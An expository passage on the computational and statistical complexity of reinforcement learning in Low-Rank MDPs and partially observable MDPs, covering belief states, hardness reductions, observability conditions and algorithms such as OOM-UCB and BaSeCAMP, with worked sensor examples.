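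The broadest question is whether any algorithm can explore Low-Rank MDPs under episodic access with a subroutine that only minimizes. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* gave a partial answer in 2026 with Opt-AC, an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy for a known reward using only supervised learning. In each round, Opt-AC fits a model of the transitions to the data and adds exploration bonuses to the rewards. It then builds the policy backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates the value of each action under the policy already chosen for later steps and picks the best one.

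Estimating the values of a fixed policy is a regression problem with a convex loss. Finding the optimal values directly is harder because of the maximum over actions. The best known reduction to regression requires the regression error to shrink at least as fast as $A^{-2H}$, which is about 10⁻¹⁸ for two actions and 30 steps. Opt-AC needs on the order of $H^5d^3A^2\log|\Theta|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where Θ is the class of models, which improves the best earlier bound for algorithms of this type by a factor of d.

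However, like Rep-UCB, Opt-AC needs a class of candidates for μ\* as well as φ\*. It must also be able to start simulations of its learned model from a distribution that covers the states the optimal policy would visit in that model. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* suggests a uniform distribution over all states, but when states are camera images, meaningful images are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so the regression would have to be extremely accurate.

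Opt-AC also doesn't contradict the hardness theorem. In the approximate lock, a model class containing the true model would have to include the layers for every possible direction w. Fitting such a model would reveal w, so the supervised learning call would solve continuous learning with errors. No algorithm published by December 2026 seems to explore Low-Rank MDPs with only the class Φ and a minimization subroutine, and no proof seems to rule out such an algorithm.

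## Partial observability: hidden states that one observation does not reveal

In a Block MDP, a learner that knew the decoder could act on the current image alone, because that image determines the room. Suppose the robot instead has a sensor that reports "kitchen" or "study" and is right 75% of the time. Both reports can occur in both rooms, so no decoder exists, and the robot has to combine several readings. This environment is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP has S latent states, A actions and O possible observations. Transitions between latent states work as in an MDP, and latent state s produces observation o with probability 𝕆(o | s). A policy can use the whole history of actions and observations.

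### Belief states

A belief state is the probability distribution over latent states given the history. If the robot's belief is b, it takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b_{\text{new}}(s') = \frac{\mathbb{O}(o\mid s')\sum_s b(s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_z \mathbb{O}(o\mid z)\sum_s b(s)\,T(z\mid s,a)}.$$

Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in the kitchen or the study, and it stays where it is. One reading of "kitchen" raises the probability that it is in the kitchen to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. The robot then tries to change rooms, which works 90% of the time, so the probability that it is in the study becomes 82%. A reading of "study" raises that to 93%.

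The best action depends only on the belief, so a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs. Dynamic programming would work if there were few beliefs. But with two actions and two observations, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible histories by step 30, and many lead to different beliefs. A grid over all possible beliefs needs a number of cells exponential in the number of latent states, S. In a Block MDP with a known decoder, only S beliefs can occur after an observation, one for each latent state.

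### Planning with a known model

Planning in a POMDP is computationally hard even for a planner that knows every probability and therefore needs no data. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete if the states are partially observed. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, most likely, no efficient program can carry out an optimal policy online, even after unlimited advance computation.

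Planning in a POMDP without any observations is NP-complete. A reduction from 3-SAT shows the hardness. The environment draws a hidden clause of a formula at random. The planner sets the variables one by one and receives a reward of 1 if its assignment satisfies that clause. Since it sees nothing, it can only choose a fixed assignment, whose value is the fraction of clauses it satisfies. The optimal value is therefore 1 exactly when the formula has a solution. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, this POMDP has only about 80,000 latent states.

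### A parity hidden in four states

Learning an unknown model adds a separate difficulty. *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* (Mossel and Roch, 2006) describes how to encode noisy parities (the LPN problem) in a hidden Markov model, a chain of latent states that produces an observation at each step, like a POMDP without actions.

The latent state consists of a random bit, which the observer sees, and a hidden running sum modulo 2. At each step, the model draws a new bit and adds it to the sum only if its position is in a secret subset. After the last bit, the observer sees the sum, flipped with some probability. The table traces one sequence for the secret 1010.

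| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In the secret subset | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hidden running sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the final observation is not flipped, the observer sees the bits 1110 followed by 0. These bits encode the equation $s_1+s_2+s_3=0$, which holds for the secret. Each sequence gives one noisy equation, so estimating the model's transition probabilities accurately would solve LPN.

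The next latent state depends on the running sum but not on the current visible bit, so two of the four rows of each transition matrix duplicate the other two, and its determinant is zero. Mossel and Roch gave a polynomial-time algorithm for hidden Markov models whose determinants are at least inverse-polynomially large, provided that no latent state is too rare.

Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* that this result concerns estimating parameters, which a learner may not need to do to find a good policy. But if the model is changed slightly so that the learner must guess the final observation and earns 1 for a correct guess, a nearly optimal policy predicts the parity and so depends on the secret. As in LPN, a modest number of episodes determines the secret, so this problem has a computational-statistical gap if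 LPN is hard.

### Few samples but an intractable search

General POMDPs can also require exponentially many samples. The combination lock without a light is a POMDP with two latent states per step, one for when all presses so far were right and one for when they weren't, and its observations don't distinguish them. Jin and colleagues use modified locks to prove that a learner may need on the order of $A^{H-1}$ samples even with a constant number of states and observations.

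They avoid such cases by assuming that the POMDP is undercomplete, with at least as many observations as latent states, and that the smallest singular value of each observation matrix is at least some α > 0. Each column of the matrix lists the probabilities of the observations in one latent state. If the smallest singular value is positive, different beliefs always give different distributions of observations. For the robot's sensor, the matrix has singular values 1 and 0.5, so α = 0.5.

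Under this assumption, the learner can describe the environment without referring to latent states. It can turn the probabilities of the next observation back into a belief by inverting the observation matrix, update the belief, and turn the result into observation probabilities again. The combined operation is a matrix $B_h$ that depends on the action and the observation at step h, and

$$\mathbb{P}(o_1,\dots,o_H\mid a_1,\dots,a_{H-1}) = \left[\,B_{H-1}\cdots B_2\,B_1\,p_1\,\right]_{o_H},$$

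where $p_1$ contains the probabilities of the first observation and the subscript picks out the entry for the last one. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, OOM-UCB, constrains these matrices using the frequencies of three consecutive observations. It needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² and polynomial in H, S, A, O and 1/α.

In each round, however, OOM-UCB has to find the model and policy with the highest value among all models that fit the data and all policies for them. This is global optimism again, and planning is already hard for a single model. Jin and colleagues do not expect a polynomial-time implementation in general.

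*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung et al., 2022) extends the sample bound to weakly revealing POMDPs, a class that excludes environments whose observations carry too little information. The class includes some POMDPs with more latent states than observations, where one observation cannot distinguish all beliefs and the learner has to combine several. The paper's algorithm replaces the matrix constraints with maximum likelihood but still chooses the policy and model optimistically.

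Deterministic transitions make the problem easy. A given action sequence always leads to the same latent state, so the learner can replay it and sample observations from that state as often as necessary. Jin and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for this case that requires only that any two latent states have clearly different observation distributions.

### Observable POMDPs

With random transitions, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, used a stronger condition on the observations. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step and for any two beliefs b and b′,

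$$\|\mathbb{O}b-\mathbb{O}b'\|_1 \ \ge\ \gamma\,\|b-b'\|_1.$$

The vector 𝕆b contains the observation probabilities under belief b, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. For example, a sensor that shows the true state half the time and a uniformly random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. The robot's sensor is the two-room case of this example. The condition allows any transitions and restricts only the observations, which a designer can often improve with better sensors.

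A similar condition on pairs of states, instead of pairs of beliefs, would not be enough. Golowich and colleagues show this by replacing each hidden clause in the 3-SAT environment above with a pair of twin states. One twin shows a random number from one half of a list, and the other shows one from the other half. Each clause splits the list differently, so any two states have clearly different observation distributions. But the planner doesn't know which twin it is in, and averaged over the two twins, every clause gives the same uniform distribution, so the observations do not reveal the clause.

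### Why old observations stop mattering

Suppose a second robot joins the first midway through an episode. It starts with a uniform belief and from then on sees the same actions and observations. Golowich and colleagues prove that, under observability, the two beliefs become nearly equal on average after a short time.

Taking an action never moves the beliefs further apart, because both robots apply the same transition probabilities. An observation brings them closer on average. If b is the correct belief and b′ the other one, their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, satisfies

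$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(b_{\text{new}}\,\|\,b'_{\text{new}})\right] = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,b') - \mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{O}b\,\|\,\mathbb{O}b').$$

The last term is positive whenever the beliefs differ, since under observability they then imply different distributions over observations. Suppose the first robot knows that it is in the kitchen and the second gives the kitchen even odds. The divergence is 0.69 before a reading and averages 0.56 after it. A wrong reading raises it to 1.39, but only a quarter of readings are wrong.

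This formula alone gives slow convergence. Observability guarantees a decrease of about $\gamma^2\|b-b'\|_1^2/2$, which can be proportional to the square of the divergence. The decrease therefore shrinks as the beliefs approach each other, and the robot might need a number of steps proportional to 1/ε to reach an error of ε. Golowich and colleagues found that whenever the average decrease is this small, the divergence varies a lot between observations. Because the square root is concave, this variation lowers the average square root of the divergence. That average therefore shrinks by a constant factor per step unless the divergence is large. The number of steps grows only like $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$, or like $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4$ by a similar argument with another divergence.

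### How long a window has to be

If the robot stays in the kitchen, we can calculate the second robot's error exactly. After t readings, k of them correct, the second robot assigns the study a probability of $1/(1+3^{2k-t})$. The table shows the average of this probability.

| Readings | Average probability assigned to the wrong room |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 6.5% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
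| 40 | 0.05% |

A planner can therefore use only the last L actions and observations. Golowich and colleagues' algorithm treats each such window as a state, computes its belief by starting from the uniform distribution L steps earlier, and runs dynamic programming. The proof guarantees a loss of at most ε over H steps if the average distance between this belief and the one computed from the full history is at most $\varepsilon/(2H^2)$. For H = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁸. The example reaches it after 107 readings, and doubling H adds only nine more.

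For general γ-observable POMDPs, the algorithm runs in time

$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for a constant C. This is quasi-polynomial for fixed γ, since the exponent grows only logarithmically. It is still large in practice. With two actions and two observations, there are about 10⁶⁴ windows of length 107. The general guarantee is also much weaker than the example suggests. With the constants in the proof, the same accuracy at γ = 1/2 would require a window of about 22 million steps, far longer than the episode.

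Less accurate sensors require longer windows. If the sensor is right only 55% of the time, the example needs about 3,000 readings instead of 107. Golowich and colleagues use this kind of sensor to prove that the dependence on 1/γ² is the best possible.

### Why the planner is not polynomial

Golowich and colleagues also prove that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm can plan in γ-observable POMDPs in time

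$$(SAHO)^{o(\log(SAHO/\varepsilon)/\gamma)}.$$

This construction again hides a random clause, but now the sensor shows the complete state with probability γ and a random state otherwise. The planner can read the clause from one observation of the complete state, so each attempt must be short. Each action sets about √(γn) of the n variables, and an attempt takes about √(n/γ) steps. For n = 100 and γ = 1/4, the planner sets five variables per action and finishes in 20 steps. The probability that the sensor shows only random states during an attempt is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

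In those attempts, the planner knows nothing about the clause, so if the formula has 400 clauses and no solution, the planner fails with probability at least 1/400. The environment repeats the attempt with new clauses and gives a reward only if no attempt fails. Over 100,000 attempts, the planner is more likely than not to fail at least once. If the formula has a solution, the planner uses it every time and always earns the reward.

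The POMDP's size K, which includes the number of attempts, is roughly $e^{2\sqrt{\gamma n}}$, so $(\log K)^2/\gamma$ is about 4n. A planner with running time $K^{o(\log K/\gamma)}$ would therefore solve 3-SAT in time $2^{o(n)}$, which contradicts ETH.

### Learning without an oracle

*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends the method to unknown models. Its algorithm, BaSeCAMP, plays an exploratory policy until L steps before the step of interest, then takes random actions and counts how often each observation follows each window. These estimates are reliable only if the exploratory policy reaches every reachable latent state reasonably often, but the learner never sees the latent states.

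BaSeCAMP solves this problem with a barycentric spanner, as VoX does, but builds it from observation probabilities instead of learned features. It finds the spanner by dynamic programming in its estimated model. Observation probabilities are a linear function of latent-state probabilities, and observability makes this function one-to-one. The same coefficients therefore express both a policy's observation probabilities and its latent-state probabilities in terms of the spanner. In the estimated model, a random member of the spanner reaches each latent state at least 1/(4O²) times as often as any other policy.

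Because of errors in the model, the learner can still miss states that are hard to reach. BaSeCAMP, like PCE, therefore rebuilds the model in rounds and keeps the policies from every round. After more than SH rounds, at least one model is good, and the learner tests the best policy from each model on new episodes.

To come within α of the optimum, BaSeCAMP needs time and samples of at most $(OA)^{CL}$, up to a factor for the failure probability, where

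$$L = \min\left(\frac{\ell}{\gamma^4},\ \frac{\ell^2}{\gamma^2}\right), \qquad \ell = \log\frac{HSO}{\alpha\gamma}.$$

The lower bound for planning also applies to learning, because anyone who knows a model can plan by running the learner on a simulation of it. BaSeCAMP is faster than OOM-UCB but needs more data, since OOM-UCB uses only polynomially many samples. Golowich and colleagues left open whether one algorithm could run in quasi-polynomial time with polynomially many samples.

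### Developments in 2026

The planning lower bound assumed ETH, which was refuted in October 2026. Proving NP-hardness instead is unlikely to work, because a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to planning with a fixed γ would let the quasi-polynomial planner solve 3-SAT in quasi-polynomial time.

A weaker assumption than ETH is still enough. If 3-SAT takes time $2^{n^\kappa}$, planning takes time of about $\exp((\log K)^{2\kappa})$, because n is proportional to $(\log K)^2$ for fixed γ. This is super-polynomial only if κ is greater than 1/2. Gasarch's replacement for ETH is therefore too weak for this construction, since it assumes the 3-SAT bound only for some κ between 0 and 1. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 have exponents that are nearly linear in n, so they are compatible with a super-polynomial bound, but an algorithm with running time $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ would rule out getting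 one from this construction.

*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) seeks to relax two common assumptions about the model, one on the transition matrices of the actions and one on how well observations reveal the state. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) examines how fitting the observed data relates to recovering the model's parameters, the task that Mossel and Roch connected to LPN.
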